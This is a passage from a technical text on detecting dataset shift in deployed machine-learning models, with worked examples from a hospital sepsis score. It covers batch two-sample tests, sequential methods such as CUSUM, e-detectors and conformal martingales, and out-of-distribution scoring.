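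The kind of shift affected detection more than the choice of method did. The best-performing test detected the one-class samples every time with 20 images, but detected the weakest noise 10% of the time even with 10,000. With 1,000 images, it detected shifts 54% of the time when a tenth of the images were affected and 84% of the time when all of them were.

These results still influence practice, but they come from small images and artificial changes. Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2026, and their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 points on average. They re-ran the MMD test and the KS tests on pixels and on random projections, but not the method that performed best in the original study. The averages also obscure large differences between datasets. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combined shift on MNIST, but only about 60% of them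 on CIFAR-10.

In later work on medical images, a different method, the domain classifier, did best overall. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina and simulated changes in image quality and in the patients' sex, ethnicity and other illnesses. With 500 training images and 500 test images, the domain classifier detected every shift in image quality and in other illnesses. It was also the only method to detect a change in patients' sex, which experts cannot tell from a retinal image, but it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. Collecting that many new cases would take 60 days at a hospital with 500 patients a day. Black-box detection was weaker for most shifts, partly because of the Bonferroni correction, but it requires no training on new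 data.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why different tests do best in different comparisons. In chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, tests on the model's outputs were best at detecting changes in disease frequency. They detected under 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients, and 25% of scanner changes in a set of 250 mammography exams. MMD on a network's internal description of the images detected at least 80% of those scanner changes, unless the network had random weights, but under half of the changes in disease frequency. With 1,000 images, a combination of the two tests detected more than 80% of shifts of nearly every kind.

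Networks trained without labels detected shifts in patients' sex 85% of the time with 250 images. The diagnostic model's internal representations did worse, presumably because its training had favoured features relevant to the diagnosis.

A test can detect changes that do not affect a model's predictions, so more detections are not always better. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal descriptions in two chest X-ray models in directions that the final layer cancels out, which left all 18 outputs the same to within rounding error. MMD on the internal description raised an alarm in all six trials, and MMD on the outputs raised none. When they altered the images in 30 ways, the alarm rates were 97% for the internal description and 52% for the outputs. Alarms from the internal description can still be useful, for instance as evidence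 of a faulty scanner, but they are weak evidence that predictions have changed.

MMD alarms may also give little information about the size of a shift. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), MMD on internal descriptions flagged all 120 shifted streams of text at the first possible moment, while KS tests on the classifiers' scores took longer for some shifts than for others. It makes sense for the example hospital to test both the 40 measurements and the risk score and keep the results separate. A change in the measurements alone is a reason to check the data feed, but a change in the score is more urgent.

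### Choosing the reference data

The training data are a poor reference for tests on a model's outputs. Models are often more confident about the cases they were fitted to than about new ones, so their scores can differ even when the population is the same. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing new images with a validation set held out of training. Roschewitz and colleagues also recommend using data like those used to validate the model, and found 2,000 reference images sufficient for batches of 500.

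The reference should also match the batch in season, weekday and site. Suppose that 27.6% of the hospital's weekday patients and 36% of its weekend patients are over 65, which averages 30% over a week. If the hospital compares each weekend's 1,000 patients with the weekly average, it will get a z of about 4, and an alarm, on most weekends. Comparing them with patients from earlier weekends avoids these alarms. Likewise, the hospital can compare January with previous Januaries and one clinic with its own past. The drawback is a smaller and sometimes older reference sample.

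Matching is harder when the context is a mixture, such as a batch with data from five clinics in new proportions. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) presents a version of MMD for this case. The analyst specifies which context may change, and the test responds only to differences that the context cannot explain. This choice requires judgement, because the test will not flag a harmful change in that context.

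*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes reference data that stay fixed and reference data that move forward in time. A moving reference can hide slow change. Suppose the share of a hospital's patients who are over 65 rises by half a point a month. Comparing each month's 15,000 new patients with the previous month's gives a z-score of about 1, which is too small to stand out, yet after 20 months the share has gone from 30% to 40%. With a large fixed reference, the z-score reaches 4 by the third month. The hospital could keep both a fixed and a moving reference, since the moving one is better at dating a sudden change.

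Careless sampling can make a test useless. Pullu and colleagues artificially changed part of a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol, then compared successive blocks of the table with a reference. The KS tests raised an alarm on every block, changed or not. Some columns behaved like identification numbers, and the reference was the first rows of another table rather than a random sample. A hospital would get the same result if it tested admission numbers, which are always higher in new data.

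An approximate version of MMD did better on the same table. Pullu and colleagues set its alarm level from 29 blocks without injected changes. When the changes were strong, it flagged 80.4% of the changed blocks and 3.2% of the unchanged ones, though some of the unchanged blocks had also been used to set the alarm level. It could not reliably detect changes that flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels. A hospital can run a similar check by counting the alarms on past batches from periods with no known change.

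### Chest X-rays at the start of Covid-19

Most of the shifts described so far were simulated, but Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real one in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for detecting 14 findings. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs became frequent, and fewer people came in with other diseases.

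The study compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. An MMD test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the arrival of Covid-19 after a delay. It also detected the end of the first wave, as might be expected, because the reference period moves forward and by then included the wave. The model's average AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient with a finding above one without it, barely changed.

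Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures are a poor way to detect drift. Less worryingly, the result could also mean that the patients changed and the model still performed well. However, the averages could have hidden a decline in performance on individual findings. The true labels may also have drifted, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports.

They then simulated changes by replacing part of a sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the combined test to detect the change, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. The younger group originally made up 6% of patients and the older group 62%, so these replacements raised their shares to about 11% and 73%. The effect sizes are 0.20 and 0.23, much closer than 5% and 30% suggest, so the different starting shares explain part of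 the gap. Starting shares don't explain everything, because extra outpatients (19% of patients) were harder to detect than extra inpatients (57%).

Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers added men, the p-value fell below 5% once they had added an extra 40% with samples of 4,000, but it never fell below 10% with samples of 500. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Samples of 500 were enough to detect the arrival of Covid-19, probably because it changed so much at once.

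Similar tests have found changes in ordinary patient records, which are closer to the example hospital's data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitoring method, which did not use outcomes, detected shifts linked to demographics, type of hospital, source of admission and laboratory assays.

### Finding the cases behind an alarm

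After a test raises an alarm, a good first step in finding out what changed is to run a separate KS test on each measurement and look at the one with the smallest p-value. If that is creatinine, and its median has risen from 1 to 88, the laboratory has probably switched its units from mg/dL to µmol/L.

When no single measurement stands out, a domain classifier can rank the new cases by how confidently it identifies them as new. The hospital might read the top 50 records and find that most belong to patients from one nursing home. Rabanser and colleagues used this method after their tests unexpectedly found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be a random split. Many of the top-ranked images were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the difference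 did not harm the model.

Roschewitz and colleagues automated the step of identifying what kind of shift has occurred. Their method uses the model's outputs to estimate how common the disease is in the new batch, resamples the reference data to match that frequency, and compares the images again. If the difference disappears, a change in disease frequency explains it. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and a further test on the outputs shows whether disease frequency has changed as well. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of changes in disease frequency alone and 85% of shifts that combined both changes.

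The right remedy depends on the cause of the drift. Recalibrating to account for a disease becoming more common can make the model worse if the real cause is a new scanner. But the method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population. Kore and colleagues knew of no trustworthy automatic way to find the cause of a drift, so for now people who know the wards and equipment have to find it.

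## Detecting a change in a continuing stream

The hospital scores patients every day, so a single comparison of old and new data is not enough. But if it repeats a two-sample test every evening at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 unchanged days is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Heinrichs notes that an analyst can compensate by making each test stricter, but expects this to be more cautious than necessary.

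A daily test also leaves out the results from earlier days. If the staff find 14 errors in 100 checks on each of five days, no single day looks alarming, but the total is 70 errors in 500 checks, which is three standard deviations above the normal 50.

*Sequential change detection* avoids both problems by updating one running measure of evidence as each case arrives. The *average run length* is the mean number of cases seen by the time the alarm sounds if nothing ever changes. The *expected detection delay*, the mean time from a change to the alarm, depends on when the change happens, so statisticians usually quote the worst case. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes two versions of this worst case. Gary Lorden's version assumes the worst possible moment for the change and the worst possible data before it, while Moshe Pollak's later version assumes only the worst moment.

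The average run length also gives the chance of a false alarm over any period, because the waiting time roughly follows an exponential distribution, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* explains. With a run length of 10,000 checked cases, or 100 days at this hospital, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%, within 30 days and 97% within a year. The staff can expect to investigate three or four false alarms a year.

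### CUSUM

The best-known sequential method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954. Suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise in the model's error rate from 10% to 15%. For each checked score, it asks how much more probable the result would be at the higher rate. The logarithm of that ratio is the *log-likelihood ratio*. An error adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405, to the running sum. A correct score adds ln(0.85/0.90), which is −0.057. If the sum falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero:

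Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))),

where f₀ and f₁ are the probabilities of the result xₙ before and after the change. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold b. The first few steps might look like this:

| Checked score | Result | Added | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.057 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | Error | +0.405 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Correct | −0.057 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Error | +0.405 | 0.75 |
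| 5 | Correct | −0.057 | 0.70 |
| 6 | Error | +0.405 | 1.10 |

At an error rate of 10%, there are nine correct scores for every error, and together they subtract more than the error adds, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 15%, there are fewer than six correct scores for every error, too few to offset what the error adds, so the sum climbs.

Without the reset, a long period of normal performance would hide a later change. After 1,000 cases at the normal rate, the sum would stand at about −11, and the model would have to make errors at the higher rate for about 900 cases to bring it back to zero. The reset also deals with the unknown date of the change. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows that the sum with resets equals the largest total from any possible starting date. The hospital needs to store only one number to calculate it.

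Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated a stream whose mean rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to notice on a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

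### How long detection takes

After the change, the sum rises on average by

D = 0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 ≈ 0.0122

per case. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new distribution and the old one, and it measures how easily data from the new one reveal the difference. The sum needs about b/D cases to reach the threshold.

The link between b and false alarms comes from the likelihood ratio itself, before taking logarithms. An error multiplies it by 1.5 and a correct score by 0.944. While the error rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and stays at 1 on average can reach e^b with a probability of at most 1 in e^b. Each time the sum starts from zero, it therefore has at most that chance of reaching b before it falls back. It needs at least e^b attempts on average, and each attempt takes at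 least one case, so the average run length is at least e^b. Setting b to the logarithm of the desired run length gives

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D.

Lorden proved in 1971 that, for very long run lengths, CUSUM achieves this delay and no other method can do appreciably better. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure of delay at any run length. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces much of Lorden's early work on the subject to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

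For a run length of 10,000 checked cases, the formula gives a delay of 9.21/0.0122, or about 750 cases, which is 7.5 days at 100 checks a day. For a rise from 10% to 30%, D is 0.154 and the delay is about 60 cases, less than a day. The size of the change affects the delay much more than the run length does. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 190 cases to the delay for the smaller rise.

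The formula overstates the delay at run lengths a hospital would use, because e^b is only a lower limit on the run length. For a rise in the mean of one standard deviation, a table in *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) shows CUSUM reaching a run length of 5,000 when e^b is 788. The gap is wider for small changes. By standard approximations, a threshold of 9.21 would give the hospital a run length of about a million cases, or one false alarm in 28 years. A threshold of about 4.6 would give the intended 10,000, and CUSUM would then detect the rise to 15% in about 300 cases, or three days.

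These tuned figures allow a fair comparison with the daily error limits described earlier, which are a simple *Shewhart chart*. With the limit at 20, which gives one false alarm in 500 days, a rise to 15% takes more than nine days to detect. CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate takes a little over four days. At one false alarm in 25 days, the two methods take about the same time. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart is best for maximising the chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs.

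CUSUM requires the hospital to specify in advance the change it wants to detect. In a chart built to detect a rise to 15%, the sum tends to fall whenever the true rate is below 12.4%, so a rise to 12% triggers an alarm only if errors happen to cluster by chance. The same chart detects a rise to 30%, but at a threshold of 9.21 it takes about 110 cases, compared with 60 for a chart built for 30%. A common remedy is to run several charts at once, each built for a different rise.

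Noonan also points out that most of the theory assumes a permanent change. If a change lasts for a known time, such as a week, the analyst can instead add up the log-likelihood ratios over a moving window of that length.

### Shiryaev–Roberts and calibration periods

CUSUM keeps the starting date that best fits a change. The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure*, which dates from the 1960s, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates:

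Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) · f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ), with R₀ = 0.

If the first three checked scores are wrong, correct and wrong, R goes from 1.5 to 2.5 × 0.944 = 2.36 and then to 3.36 × 1.5 = 5.04. Before any change, R grows by exactly 1 per case on average, so it takes an average of at least 10,000 cases to reach 10,000. The hospital can therefore set the threshold to the average run length it wants.

With that threshold, the procedure would detect the rise to 15% after about 350 cases if the change came at the very start. A tuned CUSUM would be slightly faster, but this procedure needs no tuning. Noonan reports that CUSUM is noticeably better by Lorden's measure when the change is very small. Shiryaev–Roberts is better at detecting a small change that comes long after monitoring began, when the analyst has restarted the procedure after many false alarms. The differences shrink for larger changes.

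Both methods assume the normal error rate is known, but in practice the hospital has to estimate it. In 1996 the econometricians Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed monitoring new data against a *calibration period*, a stretch of data from before monitoring began in which the relation was stable. Their guarantee on false alarms is *asymptotic*, meaning it becomes accurate as the calibration period grows. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with greatly simplifying the control of false alarms and builds on it to monitor text and images.

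A short calibration period can cause a chart to raise false alarms. If the hospital calibrates on one day's 100 checks, its estimate of the error rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A model that errs on 13% of patients could easily show 10% that day. A CUSUM built to detect a rise from 10% to 15% would then drift upwards from the start, even though the model's error rate had not changed. With ten days of checks, the standard error falls to about 1 point, which makes this mistake unlikely.

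### Betting against "nothing has changed"

The factors 1.5 and 0.944 can also describe a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the next checked score will be wrong. An error multiplies the money by 1.5, and a correct score multiplies it by 0.944. If the error rate is 10%, the bet is fair and the gambler can get rich only by luck. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the rate has risen above 10%.

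Under *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, a gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in c chance of ever multiplying the starting money by c. The hospital could check the gambler's wealth after every case for years and raise an alarm when it reaches 20 times the starting money. The total chance of a false alarm would be at most 5%, compared with 79% in one month of daily tests.

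More generally, each case multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(z − 0.10), where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct score, and λ is the betting rate. Setting λ to 0.556 gives the factors 1.5 and 0.944. The bet is fair or unfavourable as long as the chance of an error on the next case, given everything seen so far, is at most 10%. This does not require specifying the full distribution of the data or assuming that cases are independent. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of bet to test whether a model's risk stays below a limit.

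Wealth of this kind is an *e-process*, a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value at the time the analyst stops is at most 1 if nothing has changed, whatever the stopping rule. A likelihood ratio is an e-process, but e-processes also exist for problems where nobody can write down a likelihood.

One long bet makes a poor monitor for the same reason as a CUSUM without resets. After 1,000 cases at the normal error rate, the gambler would typically have about one fifty-thousandth of a unit left. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, therefore start a new bet of one unit with every case. They then track either the total wealth across all the bets, which generalises Shiryaev–Roberts, or the largest single fortune, which generalises CUSUM. Both are *e-detectors*. A process M is an e-detector if, when nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time τ is no more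 than the expected value of τ:

E(M_τ) ≤ E(τ).

In betting terms, each case adds one new unit of stake, so the total wealth M can't on average exceed the number of cases. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, the average run length must therefore be at least 1/α. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees the hospital an average of at least 10,000 cases between false alarms, without simulation or a large stock of past data.

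Shin and colleagues also give an upper limit on the delay when the cases after the change are independent and come from one distribution:

delay ≤ ln(1/α)/m + v/m² + 1,

where m and v are the mean and variance of the logarithm of the betting factor after the change. For the rise to 15%, with the same two factors, the limit is about 940 cases. The actual delay would be much shorter if the hospital tracked total wealth, because the method then reduces to Shiryaev–Roberts, which takes about 350. They recommend the total over the largest fortune when the thresholds are equal, since the total always crosses at least as early.

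Their main example is the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They wanted to detect an improvement in the average points difference per game from −1 or worse to better than +1. These differences are whole numbers whose spread varies between seasons, so no standard distribution fits them well. The method assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. With a run length of at least 1,000 games (more than ten seasons), it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

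The gambler still has to choose how much to bet, and the best amount depends on the size of the change. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the hospital can divide its stake among bets suited to error rates of 12%, 15% and 30%. If the rate then rises to 15%, dividing the stake delays the alarm by roughly 90 cases at most, compared with staking everything on the 15% bet. Taking the largest of the three e-detectors instead of their average would in general break the guarantee.

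A hospital might prefer to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show how to do this by capping the total of all starting stakes at one unit. Later bets must start smaller, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time the monitor has been running. For a monitor that runs for years, a limit on the average run length is usually more practical.

### Conformal test martingales

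The bets above require checked outcomes, or at least a quantity with a known normal level. *Conformal test martingales* can monitor whole patient records without such a level. A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value equals its present one, like the wealth of someone making fair bets. These tests require only that normal data be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging distribution satisfy this.

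The analyst first chooses a score for how strange a case is. If outcomes have been checked, the score could be the difference between the outcome and the model's prediction. A score based on inputs alone, such as the distance to the most similar earlier patient, lets the hospital use all 500 patients a day. The *conformal p-value* of a new case is the share of all cases so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If four of 99 earlier patients are stranger than the new one, p falls between 0.04 and 0.05. As long as the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

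The gambler can then bet that p will be small, for example with a bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p. A p of 0.045 multiplies it by 1.455, and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The multiplier averages 1 over all values of p, so the bet is fair. An alarm is evidence that the data are no longer exchangeable, but the cause may be harmless, such as an influx of young patients on whom the model does well.

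*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a weighted version that tolerates this kind of change. It weights each earlier case by how much more or less common such patients have become. If influenza raises the share of patients over seventy from a third to a half, each earlier patient in that group counts 1.5 times and each younger one 0.75 times. The weights are learned from a domain classifier, so the method tests jointly whether the relation between inputs and outcome is unchanged and whether the weights are correct.

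WATCH runs two monitors. One uses only the inputs and starts the reweighting when it detects a change. The main monitor also uses the outcomes. If both raise an alarm, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting to handle. If only the main monitor does, they diagnose concept drift. This diagnosis is less reliable, since the input monitor may have missed a change in the inputs.

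In a test on a US survey of medical spending, the mix of people changed after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, but the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. The weighted one did not. In tests with harmful concept drift, this tolerance barely delayed detection. On the medical data, the weighted martingale took 116 cases on average to detect the drift, and the ordinary one took 115. A method that tracked the error of the prediction ranges directly took 475 to 537 cases with comparable control of false alarms. Under the looser control of a run length of 20,000, the martingales' advantage over this method was much smaller, and on bicycle-rental data the two approaches were about equal.

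The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption. Without it, each weighted p-value can be evenly spread and still depend on the ones before it, and this dependence makes the bets unfair. The corrected version gives a counterexample with three observations and adds the condition that a new case may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests already meets this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

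Tolerance can also hide a real loss of accuracy. In the influenza example, the older mix of patients raises the model's error rate to 12.5%, but a perfectly weighted monitor would treat that rise as expected. WATCH adjusts the model's prediction ranges to compensate. A hospital that uses only a risk score has no such correction, so it should chart the raw error rate separately.

### Dependence, seasons and slow drift

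The guarantees on false alarms hold only while normal data meet each method's assumptions:

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What normal data must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts | Error rates before and after the change | Independent cases with a constant error rate |
| E-detector on errors | Highest acceptable error rate | Chance of an error never above that rate, given the past |
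| Zhou and colleagues' calibrated e-detector | Sample from a stable period | Independent cases from the same distribution as the sample |
| Conformal martingale | Strangeness score | Every ordering equally likely |
| Weighted conformal martingale | Strangeness score and weights | Same relation between inputs and outcome; correct weights |

Hospital data often show *serial dependence*, meaning that neighbouring cases resemble each other. An outbreak on one ward, for example, may cause several bad days in a row. Suppose the daily error counts vary as much as before, but counts on successive days have a correlation of 0.3, which weakens as the days get further apart. By a rough calculation, the run length of the tuned CUSUM falls from 10,000 cases to fewer than 2,000.

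An e-detector can handle dependent data, but its hypothesis then limits the chance of an error on each day given the previous days, not just the long-run average. If bad days cluster, the chance of an error on the day after a bad one is above 10% even when the long-run average is exactly 10%. The gambler can win by betting on errors after bad days, so the hospital may get an alarm although the model's average performance hasn't changed. When cases are dependent, conformal martingales can also raise an alarm without such a change, because the order of the cases carries information.

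Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data that uses the probability of each result given all the earlier ones. This requires a model of the dependence. Heinrichs instead estimates the *long-run variance*, which adds the correlations between different times to the ordinary variance, and widens the alarm limits accordingly. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the long-run variance is nearly twice the ordinary one. Heinrichs's method also has a built-in tolerance, so it ignores trivial changes.

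Seasonal change causes alarms at predictable times. If influenza raises the error rate to 12.5% every winter, the tuned CUSUM will sound about nine days into the season on average. The error rate has risen, but the alarm is no use to a hospital that has already decided to accept the usual winter increase. The hospital can avoid such alarms by comparing each result with the rate expected for that kind of patient, for example 5% for younger patients and 20% for those over seventy. An ordinary conformal martingale has the same problem, because winter patients differ from the summer patients they are compared with.

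Slow drift leads to missed changes. If the error rate rises from 10% by half a percentage point a month, it takes nearly five months to reach 12.4%, the rate at which a CUSUM built to detect a rise to 15% begins to climb on average. An alarm may come sooner by chance. The formula for the delay doesn't apply here because it assumes a sudden jump. A second chart built for a smaller rise, such as 10% to 12%, would respond earlier but would need more cases to tell the two rates apart.

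If every new patient joins the comparison pool, a conformal martingale can miss slow drift for the same reason a moving reference can. A fixed pool avoids this, but the hospital then has to decide when a lasting change in its patients justifies replacing the pool.

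## Flagging single inputs that look unfamiliar

Batch tests and running charts need many cases, but sometimes a person has to decide whether to trust one prediction before acting on it. Suppose the example hospital fitted its sepsis model without any maternity patients. A general ward then takes in a woman in late pregnancy because the maternity ward is full. Late pregnancy normally raises the pulse and the white-cell count and lowers creatinine, so the model may treat healthy values as signs of infection. She is one of 500 patients, so she changes the share of patients in any group by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is too little for a batch test to detect.

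*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means deciding whether a single input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. It can't replace tests on batches of inputs, because a population can change without any individual case being unusual. For example, when influenza brings in more older patients, a batch test can detect the change, but each of those patients resembles many in the training data.

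### Five ways to score an input

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. Several scores come from a classifier already in use. A neural-network classifier converts an input into a list of numbers called *features*, then converts the features into one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

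The *maximum softmax probability* is the highest of these probabilities. The *energy score* is the logarithm of the total before the division:

energy score = ln Σ exp(logit).

Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 97.6% and an energy score of 5.0. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 give the same top probability but an energy score of only 1.0. The energy score therefore retains the overall size of the logits, which the softmax function discards. (Some writers define energy with the opposite sign.)

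The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class. The score is

s(x) = −min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where z stands for the input's features, μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8. An input one standard deviation above average on both has a squared distance of 1.1. An input one standard deviation above on the first and one below on the second has a squared distance of 10, because that combination is rare.

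An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately for the same task. The models may disagree where the training data were too sparse to determine the answer. Suppose two models put a patient's sepsis risk at 10% and 90%. Their average, 50%, has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement. If both models put the risk at 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, but none of it would come from disagreement.

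A *density model* ignores the classes and estimates how probable the inputs themselves are. Inputs with a low estimated density count as foreign.

### AUROC

Researchers usually rate these scores by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random foreign one, with ties counting as half:

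AUROC = P(s(familiar) > s(foreign)) + ½ P(s(familiar) = s(foreign)).

Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the score tends to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

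Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that the AUROC does not depend on how common foreign inputs are. This is convenient for comparing methods, but the hospital can't tell from a high AUROC what share of its flags will be correct. Another common measure is how many foreign inputs pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs through.

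### Why an uncertain or distant input may not be foreign

A classifier is trained only to separate the classes it knows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores based on such a classifier therefore can't reliably identify foreign inputs. Uncertainty about an input's class is different from evidence that the input is foreign. A patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 50% may be a familiar borderline case, while the pregnant patient, a foreign input, may get a confident score of 90%.

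Li and colleagues found both kinds of mistake with ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its pictures show objects from several classes, so classifiers are uncertain about them even though they come from the training distribution. Scores based on logits separated these pictures from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the classifiers were as confident about foreign pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. When the threshold for these scores was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones, on average across 14 models.

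Distance can also fail to flag an unfamiliar patient. Suppose the pregnant patient's pulse and white-cell count are each one standard deviation above average and her creatinine is one below. If the three measurements are uncorrelated, her squared distance is 3, which is the average for familiar patients.

To test this on images, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs, whose features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats because training had not required the classifier to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. This is an extreme case, since a classifier with only three classes needs few features.

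Larger classifiers learn more useful features, but a distance computed from all features can obscure the useful ones with irrelevant variation. Li and colleagues measured this with four ImageNet models. They used the foreign images to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. A real detector could not make this choice, because the best directions for one set of foreign images made detection worse on others, and it would not know in advance which images it would meet.

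Several proposed remedies leave this problem in place:

- **Larger models.** Li and colleagues estimated the best result possible from a model's features by training a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign examples. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set. No practical score matched it.
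- **Outlier exposure.** This method trains the classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a collection of foreign images. It improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which differed greatly from the outliers. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes.
- **An extra class for foreign inputs.** With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.
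- **Ensembles and related methods.** As familiar data accumulate, the models agree more and their disagreement becomes a weaker signal, although foreign inputs are as foreign as before.

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim that no such score works reliably on kinds of input nobody anticipated. They acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. A more flexible classifier might also separate some of the images their linear one could not.

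### Density models and house numbers

Density models learn about the familiar inputs directly, but they can still rate unfamiliar images as more likely than images like those they were trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on the house numbers, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of density model behaved the same way. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, cite AUROCs below 0.1 for this pair of datasets, far worse than guessing.

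The problem did not occur in reverse. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images get the highest likelihoods and complex ones the lowest, and *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also links the failure to foreign data that are simpler than the training data. For familiar data P, foreign data Q and a model p, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is

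KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is entropy, which is low for simple data. A good detector needs this difference to be positive. The first term is large if the foreign data look unlike what the model learned, and the second is small if the model fits well. But if Q is much simpler than P, the entropy terms can outweigh both.

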